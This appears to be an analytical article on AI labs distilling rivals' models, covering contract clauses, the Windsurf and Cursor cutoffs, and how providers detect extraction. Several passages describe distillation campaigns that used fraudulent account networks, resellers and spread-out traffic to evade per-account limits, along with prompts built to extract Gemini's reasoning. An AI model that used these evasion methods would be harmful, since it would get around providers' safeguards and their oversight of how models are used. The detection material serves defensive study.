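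Meta had a particular reason to worry about ordinary code, because it wanted to use its engineers' daily work to improve its models. Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that the company asked thousands of engineers to use MetaCode in their daily work for this purpose. Maher Saba, who runs the applied AI division, also asked engineers across Meta to write at least one code change a week to help improve the models. If an engineer wrote that change with Claude Code, Meta would be training on Claude's work in the belief that an employee had written it.

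No public report has established that this happened, or that Anthropic or OpenAI complained. Meta may have paused because someone there had found a problem, or simply as a precaution. It told reporters only that it had clear rules for the responsible use of AI tools.

Meta also had much to lose from a dispute. It was on track to spend billions of dollars on internal AI use in 2026, and The Next Web's *Meta is telling engineers to handle Claude Code and Codex with care* (2026) noted that Google had already capped Meta's use of Gemini because it lacked capacity. If Anthropic and OpenAI had cut Meta off, its engineers would have had to rely on a tool that was not yet ready.

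Meta accepts distillation as a technique. In July 2026 it signed an open letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face that defended distillation as essential to building and evaluating models, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). In August it released the model Muse Glimmer and highlighted the use of distillation in its training. The letter asked policymakers to distinguish distillation from unauthorised data collection, and Meta's internal rules make a similar distinction.

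### xAI and its rivals' models

The most detailed reported case of one US lab training on another's outputs is that of xAI, Elon Musk's lab, which is now part of SpaceX. The evidence concerns its use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and comes from a staff message, accounts from inside the company and a few words of sworn testimony.

xAI's engineers had been using Claude through Cursor until it stopped responding in January 2026. Co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors". VentureBeat quoted the message from reporting by the technology journalist Kylie Robison. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI's access to its models for coding* carried another part, in which Wu expected "a hit on productivity" but said the loss "rly pushes us to develop our own coding product / models".

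The message is good evidence that xAI's engineers relied on Claude to program. The quoted parts contain nothing about training on Claude's outputs, although VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic had restricted the use of its models to train competitors to Claude Code. In April, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI staff had been using Claude for coding instead of the lab's own Grok. People familiar with the matter said SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective.

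The allegation about training came from Grace Kay's June 2026 article in The Information, *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It*. According to The Decoder's summary, *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, xAI had trained its coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months. After Anthropic withdrew official access in January, xAI's engineers kept using Claude through personal accounts and an intermediary.

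If that account is right, xAI trained on Claude's outputs, which Anthropic never publicly accused OpenAI of doing in 2025. The account leaves open how much of Claude's text went into training and whether xAI used Claude after January for training, everyday programming or both. By the time the report appeared, SpaceX was renting computing power to Anthropic.

On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked him whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. Musk first replied that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt took that as a yes, Musk answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*. Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way in its development, and Musk said it was standard practice "to use other AIs to validate your AI".

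The Sun Daily's *Musk admits OpenAI used to train xAI models* (2026), carrying a German news agency's report, treated this as a plain admission. WIRED's "seemingly" fits Musk's words better. His "partly" might mean that xAI distilled OpenAI's models for some versions of Grok or some stages of training, or that he accepted only part of the lawyer's description. Validating one AI with another sounds more like benchmarking or grading than training on answers.

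Musk had just defined distillation as using one AI model to train another, so his answer is hard to read as a denial. But he gave no dates, quantities or model names, and neither OpenAI nor xAI immediately answered WIRED's request for comment. The claim that xAI trained on Claude depends on The Information's reporting, with no sworn testimony to support it.

### How much distillation explains

The US government has made the strongest claim about distillation's importance. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematically extracting capabilities from US models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's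 *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

The advisory alleges that Moonshot drew on 18 US models for its Kimi K2 and K3, and that DeepSeek used several versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT to generate synthetic training data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million for leaving out the cost of distilled data. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

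None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Beijing had already called such accusations "groundless".

Chinese officials took a different position in private that month. At a meeting in Chengdu, they told US officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no firm commitments, according to AsiaOne. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but does not tell companies to distil American models. China is right that the technique is standard. The US agencies accept that it has legitimate uses but object to the scale of the collection and the methods used to get around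 providers' restrictions.

Records of who queried which model can't show how much the student improved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says this depends partly on how many outputs a company obtains and how much computing power it has for training. Lambert estimated the volume of outputs from figures Anthropic published in February 2026. He thought the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek were too few to make a noticeable difference to its next model. Moonshot and MiniMax together accounted for over 16 million exchanges. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he put their total at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He judged that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

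Such data is also cheap. At Opus 4.6's prices, 150 billion tokens would cost $750,000 if all were input, and 400 billion would cost $10 million if all were output. More data doesn't necessarily make the student model better, however. Researchers have often found that training on a particular teacher's answers makes a student worse. Lambert reports that the best teacher for open reasoning models has often been a smaller, less obvious model rather than the strongest one available.

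Timing casts doubt on one of the advisory's claims. According to Caixin Global, the agencies alleged that Moonshot had extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and suspended access worldwide within days, after a US government order. Moonshot launched K3 in July. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers in the last weeks of training, but most of K3's abilities must have come from other sources, possibly including older Claude models.

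Distillation has most of its effect early, during fine-tuning, and the best models now gain much of their ability later, through reinforcement learning on their own attempts. Beren and Lambert both conclude from this that commentators overrate distillation. Their argument is sound but incomplete, because an early step can have a disproportionately large effect.

Suppose a student solves a type of hard problem once in 10,000 tries, and the lab gives it 16 tries at each problem. It will succeed at least once on only about 0.16% of the problems, which leaves the lab almost nothing to reward. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in 20, the figure becomes

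1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁶ ≈ 0.56,

and reinforcement learning has plenty to work with. Most of the final ability would still come from the second stage, so a lab that credited each stage with the points it added would give distillation very little. Yet without it, the second stage would hardly have started.

A lab can get that start without distilling from a rival's model. Beren points out that DeepSeek did so in its original R1 research, where it trained one version of the model to reason by applying only reinforcement learning to a pre-trained base. That version was less efficient to train and behaved somewhat oddly. A lab can also let a model try each problem many times and fine-tune it on its own best attempts, though this takes more computing. Beren is not a neutral observer, since his employer Zyphra also distils from other models, but the R1 experiment is solid evidence that distillation is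 an optional shortcut. The experiment does not rule out traces of other models in the base model's web data.

Distillation is weakest on tasks that take many steps in a row. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that copying the observable behaviour of a model trained by reinforcement learning works badly over long tasks. A student that copies each step correctly 99% of the time will complete 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. After a mistake, it may face a situation the teacher's examples never covered. Reinforcement learning lets it practise recovering from its own errors. Even so, in early 2026 Lambert considered Claude's skill at long coding tasks worth distilling because no other model quite matched it, and expected rivals to catch up within months.

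Officials and developers disagree most about what would happen if Chinese labs lost access to US models. A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If distillation were the core of the six companies' strategy, blocking it effectively should slow them sharply.

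Beren expects little lasting damage, because Chinese labs could pay domestic experts to write worked solutions, as US labs already do. They prefer to distil because it is much cheaper and quicker. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies, which have their own data. This seems the more likely outcome, given the R1 experiment and the growing share of training that uses a model's own attempts. But the researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

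## What the contracts forbid, and how access has been cut off

Anyone who opens an account for a rival's model has to accept the rival's contract. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all include a *competitor clause*, which bars customers from using a model or its outputs to build something that competes with the provider. All four clauses would forbid a lab from training its next flagship model on the provider's outputs. Whether a lab may use a rival's model for ordinary programming and benchmarking depends on the provider, and sometimes on how one reads a single word in the clause.

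### Bans on training, models and products

xAI has a rule aimed specifically at training. The company's contracts now call it SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. The business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, forbids customers to train any AI system on its outputs unless their order form allows it. The new system need not compete with xAI's. A hospital that used Grok's answers to train a small program for sorting patients' letters would break the rule.

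The 1 May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses forbids customers to "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete" with OpenAI's products and services. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still refer to that agreement as a governing contract. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March, forbid customers to use the services to develop competing models, or to try to extract or replicate Google's own. Separate terms cover direct use of Google Cloud. Under either company's clause, a customer could build a rival chatbot app or coding agent as long as it did not develop a rival model.

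Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover the API, also forbid customers to "access the Services to build a competing product or service". The terms mention training competing models only as an example of this. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the contract to 17 June 2025, six weeks before Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access. Customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud accept the same clause, which AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces.

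xAI's acceptable use policy is about as broad. In the version effective from 14 August, SpaceXSI (2026) bars customers from developing models, products or services that compete with the company "whether directly or indirectly", and from helping anyone else to do so.

A ban on competing products covers more products whenever the provider enters a new market. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) notes that in January 2026 Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which handles work such as insurers' advance approval of treatments. A company that had built an approval tool on Claude the year before may have become a competitor that day without changing its product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the same month, but OpenAI's clause would affect only a health company that was developing its own models.

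Three of the four companies provide for exceptions in writing. xAI can allow training in an order form. Anthropic's clause ends "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", but it is unclear whether approval can cover everything on the list or only the last item, reselling the service. In 2025 Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty told a magazine that OpenAI could keep its access for benchmarking and safety tests. That sounds like approval, but a remark to a magazine is weak protection when Anthropic can end a customer's contract on 30 days' notice.

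OpenAI's agreement includes a "Permitted Exception", which probably covers the same two uses that OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) allowed. Under those terms, customers could use outputs to train models that classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute those models, and to fine-tune models that OpenAI offered.

The exception for classifiers could help a rival lab. It could have GPT label a sample of web pages as useful or useless, train a small classifier on the labels, and use the classifier to choose training data for its own flagship model. The classifier fits the exception, but the lab has also used OpenAI's outputs to develop a competing model, which the terms forbid. The 2023 wording does not make clear which rule prevails.

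### Four uses under each contract

The table gives the most natural reading of each contract for four ways a rival lab might use the provider's model: repairing a payroll script, repairing the code that trains the lab's own model, running a benchmark on the provider's model, and training on its answers.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI (SpaceXSI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a payroll script | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
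| Repairing training code | Forbidden | Unclear | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| Running a benchmark | Probably allowed, unless the results guide development | Probably allowed, unless the outputs guide development | Probably allowed, unless the results guide development | Unclear; publishing the scores is probably forbidden |
| Training on the answers | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the order form allows it |

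Only an unreasonable reading of "indirectly" in xAI's policy would forbid an engineer from using xAI's model to write a payroll script, on the grounds that a lab can't build models without paying its staff. The engineer could still lose access to the model, because a provider that closes a lab's account stops the harmless uses along with the forbidden ones.

The training code is harder to judge, especially under OpenAI's contract. Read literally, the contract forbids using the repaired code, because the code is an output and the engineer is using it to develop a competing model. But OpenAI may have meant only to forbid using outputs as training data. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) describes OpenAI's and Google's clauses as limits on model training. That description fits Google's clause less well, because the clause forbids using "the Services" to develop a competing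 model, and a coding assistant is plainly a service.

Most of what a lab's programmers work on is neither payroll nor training code. If the engineer repairs ChatGPT's login page, Google's clause doesn't apply, because a login page isn't a model, but Anthropic's does, because ChatGPT competes with Claude. So OpenAI's engineers could have broken Anthropic's terms in 2025 by using Claude Code for ordinary work on ChatGPT, even without training anything on Claude's answers.

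Anthropic's commercial terms, OpenAI's list of restrictions and Google's additional terms for the Gemini API have no rule on benchmarking. Whether it is allowed depends largely on what the team does with the results. A team that only publishes the scores in a launch table hasn't used them to build anything, but one that designs training around the rival's solutions has used the rival's outputs to develop a model.

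xAI used to have an explicit rule. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), the business version of 9 June, banned the use of any tools to "benchmark any Services". OpenAI included Grok in its GDPval study that autumn, though it is not clear which of xAI's terms covered the account it used.

The October 2026 version drops the ban but treats "performance information relating to the Services" as SpaceXSI's confidential information. Under that wording, a team might be allowed to measure Grok but not to publish the score, unless it was already public. The acceptable use policy also bans "adversarial prompting", so a team would need written consent to test whether Grok resists attempts to get around its safeguards.

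Staff who use a personal account are bound by different terms. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in effect since 8 October 2025, forbid automated access except with an API key or Anthropic's explicit permission. A team testing Claude through a consumer account would therefore have to enter each task by hand. The competitor clause is at least as strict as the one in the commercial terms, so the xAI engineers who reportedly turned to personal Claude accounts in early 2026 were still subject to the ban on building competing products.

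Courts have had little chance to settle these questions, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI both send most contract disputes to private arbitration. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic's terms try to prevent this by treating neither side as the drafter. Davidson and colleagues compared five providers' terms as of November 2025 and concluded that researchers often have to guess what a company intended. They had particular trouble assembling Google's rules, which were scattered across several documents.

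### What a provider can enforce

Copyright gives providers little help. In the United States a work needs a human author to be copyrighted, a rule that a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and nobody at Anthropic writes Claude's answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI also assign any rights they might have in the answers to business customers, and Google promises not to claim ownership. Anthropic makes the transfer conditional on compliance with its terms, but a customer who breaks them has no copyright to lose if the answers aren't copyrighted.

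Without copyright, providers depend on contracts, which bind only the people who agree to them. If a customer posts Claude's answers online and a rival lab collects them from the web, the customer's contract with Anthropic does not bind the lab.

Even a customer who did agree might challenge the clause. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collected and sold users' posts. The judge found that X was trying to control the copying of material it did not own, in conflict with federal copyright law. A lab accused of distillation could try a similar argument, but its position would be weaker than Bright Data's in one respect, because it would have bought the answers from the provider under an agreement about their use.

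A provider that proves a breach may not recover much. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a lab paid $10 million for Claude's answers over that period and used them to build a model that took $1 billion of business from Anthropic, Anthropic could recover at most $10 million. It could also ask a court to order the lab to stop, and the cap might not apply if Anthropic proved fraud, such as opening accounts under false names.

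OpenAI can claim more in damages. A customer who violates its list of restrictions can owe lost profits, and the liability cap does not apply to wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI lifts its cap for breaches of the acceptable use policy. Both companies would still have to prove how much of the loss came from their outputs rather than the rival's own research, which is difficult when nobody outside the rival lab knows what it trained on.

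Cutting off the account is quicker and requires much less proof. Anthropic can suspend a business customer as soon as it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the competitor clause, and it promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice. Like SpaceXSI, it can also end a business contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice.

OpenAI's agreement contains no such right. OpenAI can suspend a customer for a breach, but it can end the contract early only if the customer fails to correct a serious breach within 30 days, goes out of business or becomes insolvent. Individual subscribers have the least protection. Anthropic reserves the right to stop serving them at any time without notice, and the consumer version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) lets the company withdraw the service for "business" reasons.

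### When refusing a rival could be illegal

Companies can generally choose their customers, and competition law interferes mainly when a dominant firm refuses to deal. In the United States, even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its competitors, as the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at full retail price. The court concluded that the larger company was willing to lose money to hurt its rival.

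A lab that loses access to a model it was paying for could point to the resemblance, since its provider has also turned away a profitable customer. But the lab would first have to show that the provider had monopoly power, which is hard while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models of broadly similar ability.

European law may be somewhat more favourable to the customer. The EU's Court of Justice traditionally required a rival to show that what it had been refused was indispensable to its business. In February 2025 the court relaxed the test in a case about Android Auto, Google's software for car displays. Google had declined to make it work with an Italian company's app for charging electric cars. The court held that, because Google had opened the platform to outside developers, a refusal could be unlawful even if the app could survive without Android Auto.

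An AI provider that sells API access to almost anyone resembles Google in that case. A rival would still have to prove that the provider is dominant, and the provider could argue that it was protecting itself from distillation.

The competitor clause itself might also be open to legal challenge. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with US customers, and section 16600 of the state's business code voids agreements that restrain anyone from a lawful trade. In *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020), the state's Supreme Court held that an agreement between businesses is invalid only if it does more harm than good to competition. Anthropic's clause would probably pass that test, because it leaves customers free to compete with Claude using other tools. The case against it would be stronger if every good model came with the same ban.

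A provider can decide on its own to stop serving a particular lab, but an agreement among providers to cut the lab off at the same time could be an illegal boycott. Similar clauses in their contracts are not enough to prove such an agreement, because companies often copy one another's terms.

### Protecting investment and blocking ordinary work

The argument for competitor clauses is that copying some of a model's abilities costs much less than developing the model. Even the largest collection of Claude's answers in Lambert's estimates would have cost only about $10 million. A lab that can improve its model so cheaply can undercut the company that paid for the original research. If providers could not forbid this by contract, they would have more reason to hide their models' working, raise prices or keep their best models to themselves, and every other customer would be worse off.

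This argument supports a ban on training much better than a ban on all competing products. When Claude repairs ChatGPT's login page, GPT does not gain Claude's abilities. Anthropic could reply that its coding agent saves rivals valuable labour, and that it has no obligation to sell its best tool to competitors. That is an ordinary commercial reason, unrelated to protecting research from being copied.

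Broad clauses also give providers wide discretion. Many of Anthropic's customers sell coding tools that compete with Claude Code, so a strict reading would put them in breach unless Anthropic had approved them. In practice, Anthropic decides which competitors to tolerate, and a customer cannot be sure its use is allowed until Anthropic acts. The labs also do not always follow the rules they impose. xAI's 2025 terms forbade customers to distil Grok, yet Musk later testified that xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's models.

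Contract restrictions can also hinder independent comparison. A provider that can treat performance figures as confidential can object only to the unflattering ones, leaving buyers with a biased selection. Vague wording can have a similar effect even if the provider never complains, because a cautious lawyer will advise a research team not to run the test. A clause could forbid training and extraction while expressly allowing people to run benchmarks and publish the results. That would keep most of the protection for research and remove much of the doubt about legitimate testing.

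### Windsurf, June 2025

Windsurf, like Cursor, sold its subscribers access to models from several labs. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Anthropic then cut most of Windsurf's Claude access with less than five days' notice, according to State of AI. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief science officer, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to save it for lasting partners.

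Anthropic was responding to Windsurf's expected change of owner, and Kaplan's explanation did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. Anthropic had some reason to act before the deal closed. Windsurf handled its users' requests and Claude's answers, so buying it would have let OpenAI both use Claude and see how programmers used it.

But OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and licensed its technology. Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company and announced at the time that Windsurf had access to Claude again.

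Anthropic's precaution against OpenAI owning Windsurf disrupted Windsurf and its users, and the acquisition never happened. Windsurf had to look for other sources of Claude within days, and some users had to connect their own Anthropic accounts to keep using the models. OpenAI lost little because it did not yet own the business. Anthropic's standard terms now require 30 days' notice to end a contract without a breach, but Windsurf's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was entitled to give only five days' notice.

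### Cursor, August to November 2026

SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that its custom contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. Buying a company's shares normally leaves its contracts in place. Without the right to cancel, and if the contract otherwise resembled OpenAI's standard agreement, OpenAI would have had to prove a serious breach or keep supplying its rival until the contract expired.

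OpenAI's main reason was that, given its experience with Musk's companies, it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had "admitted" under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

The second claim goes further than Musk's quoted testimony, in which he partly conceded distillation but not a breach of contract. Still, xAI probably breached OpenAI's competitor clause if it obtained the outputs as a customer. OpenAI also argued that as its models became more capable, it had a greater responsibility to know how customers used them, and it mentioned its forthcoming model, Astra.

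Neither event involved misconduct by Cursor, but OpenAI had reason to be concerned because Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, trains Grok. State of AI reports that Cursor was also training its own model on SpaceX's computers, using traffic from developers who used the editor. If OpenAI had kept supplying Cursor, GPT's answers could have gone to a company with the means and a commercial reason to train on them. A contract could forbid SpaceX to do so, but OpenAI would have had difficulty checking whether it complied.

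OpenAI would keep its existing models available to Cursor until November, the longest notice the contract allowed, but would provide no future models in the meantime. Cursor therefore stood to miss GPT-6 Astra, the new flagship OpenAI released in September, while still selling the older models.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said his company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter, according to Shah and Kalia's Reuters report, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less". The August statements do not show whether the supply ended on 12 November.

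Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of Cursor's traffic. If that is right, Cursor itself stood to lose little, particularly as Grok 4.5 had been available on all its plans since July. But Truell had an interest in making the loss look small, and 5% of traffic could come from more than 5% of users. For example, if everyone used Cursor equally, the share would be 5% if a fifth of users each sent a quarter of their requests to OpenAI's models and the rest sent none.

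Developers who relied on those models had the most to lose. They could still connect their own OpenAI API keys to Cursor or use OpenAI's extensions, according to State of AI, but they would have to pay OpenAI separately. Others would have to switch to a different model and adapt their prompts and habits. OpenAI gave up revenue from Cursor, though it would recover some from customers who opened their own accounts. Users had 76 days' notice, far more than Windsurf's users got.

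European law offered the developers little help. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have been able to switch providers on two months' notice, with a further 30 days to move their data. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that these rules protect customers who want to leave, but not those whose provider ends the service. It is also unsettled whether API access to a model counts as a cloud service under the rules.

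Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said his company would instead add computing power to support Claude in Cursor. Yet Anthropic had stronger contractual grounds for leaving than OpenAI did, at least under its standard terms. Cursor competes with Claude Code, and Cursor's new owner also owns xAI, whose engineers Anthropic had cut off in January.

Anthropic did not explain the choice. One likely reason is revenue, since State of AI reports that developers use Claude more than any other family of models in Cursor. Another is that Anthropic needed computing power it rents from SpaceX to serve its own customers, and cutting off Cursor would have risked a dispute with SpaceX. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX securities filing that puts the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $44 billion in total, excluding the cheaper opening months. Either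 company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice.

Those interests may explain why Anthropic treated Cursor so differently from Windsurf. In 2025 it stopped supplying Windsurf when a rival was only expected to buy it, yet in 2026 it increased its support for Cursor even though a rival already owned it. According to State of AI, Kaplan did not regard Cursor as a rival in 2025 and foresaw a lasting partnership. That view will be harder to hold if the model Cursor is training starts taking customers from Claude Code.

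## How a provider detects a rival's use

A provider can detect a rival's use of its model by checking who holds an account, studying the account's requests, or testing the rival's next model for traces of the provider's outputs. Usually only an identity check will reveal a few engineers using a coding agent, while large-scale distillation also leaves patterns in the requests. Testing the finished model matters most when the rival sent no requests itself, for example because it bought stored conversations from a reseller.

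### Who holds the account

A lab that signs up under its own name, as OpenAI may have done in 2025, is easy to find. Its employees use company email addresses, the company pays the bill, and the requests come from its office network.

Intermediaries make users harder to identify, because the provider may see only the intermediary's account. When Anthropic wanted to stop xAI's engineers from using Claude through Cursor, it probably needed Cursor to identify them. In their September advisory on Chinese labs, the NSA, CISA and FBI warned that some services offering many companies' models automatically obscure details about their users. The agencies recommended that providers, cloud platforms and these services compare records, since a campaign spread across all of them may look small to each.

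Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Chinese labs have used it through resellers that open accounts under false names, spread the traffic across them and replace any that Anthropic closes. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections that appeared to come from private homes. Each of these is common among honest customers too, so a provider learns more from finding many accounts that share them than from finding them in a single account.

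The advisory suggested other warning signs, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a personal subscription with as much traffic as a whole company. Anthropic can ask holders of suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and it bans those who don't. It has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up offers, which fraudsters exploited most. Students and small companies now have to go through those checks too.

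### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the best-known public account of a provider detecting rivals' use of its models. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

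Anthropic said it had linked each campaign to a lab "with high confidence". It used network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure and request metadata (the information that accompanies a request besides its text). In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to specific researchers at the lab. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

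A link to a named researcher is much stronger evidence than a suspicious prompt, which shows what someone wants but doesn't identify them. Even a network address or a payment card can point to the wrong lab, because labs use the same resellers. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and Xiaomi were also sending requests through some of the accounts Alibaba was using.

Outsiders cannot check the attributions because Anthropic described its types of evidence but published no addresses, account records or logs. It also did not say what probability "high confidence" stands for. Anthropic had a policy interest in the result, since it argued in the same post that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, suggested that the debate over those restrictions might explain the timing of Anthropic's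 announcement, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. This interest makes evidence from other companies more valuable, though it is no reason to think Anthropic's records are false.

OpenAI told a US House committee in a memo that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where requests came from. It said DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect outputs from US models automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The News published as *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

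Just Security, a law and policy site, considers that OpenAI's memo corroborates the pattern Anthropic described. The memo does so for DeepSeek, because OpenAI relied on its own observations of how its models were used. The passages quoted from the memo provide no evidence about Moonshot, MiniMax or Anthropic's figures.

Google published its findings on the day OpenAI sent the memo. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that told Gemini to keep its thinking in the user's language. Google inferred from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said its systems had recognised the attack in real time and protected the full reasoning.

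Google did not name who was responsible. It attributed such attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world, a broader group than the Chinese labs that Anthropic and OpenAI accused. Its report is good evidence that people try to extract reasoning from Gemini, but it doesn't show who was behind the campaigns against Claude.

### Why limits on each account fail

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. An engineer can reach that number in a few days with a coding agent, which may send a separate request each time it reads a file or runs a test. A per-account limit would therefore have to be very low to stop such a campaign.

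Anthropic's September report contains enough detail to estimate daily averages for four later campaigns.

| Campaign in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
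| Moonshot, forwarding its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Its accounts were so busy that a daily limit on each one might have slowed it down. A limit low enough to stop Moonshot would also have blocked ordinary users, because Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer requests than many people send a chatbot in an afternoon.

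To find a campaign like that, the provider has to look at accounts in groups. If 1% of ordinary accounts send unusually repetitive prompts, a group of 200 unrelated accounts should contain about two that do. If the provider finds 20 among 200 accounts that share a payment method, chance is a very poor explanation, even though none of the accounts would stand out alone.

The accounts may still have an innocent connection. If a company pays with one card for accounts for each of its 200 developers, many of them will also send similar prompts. The provider can infer from the grouping that one organisation is probably behind the accounts, but it still has to find out which organisation that is and what it is using them for.

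### What a rival asks for

Anthropic gave an example of a prompt, similar to many it had seen, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt once, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

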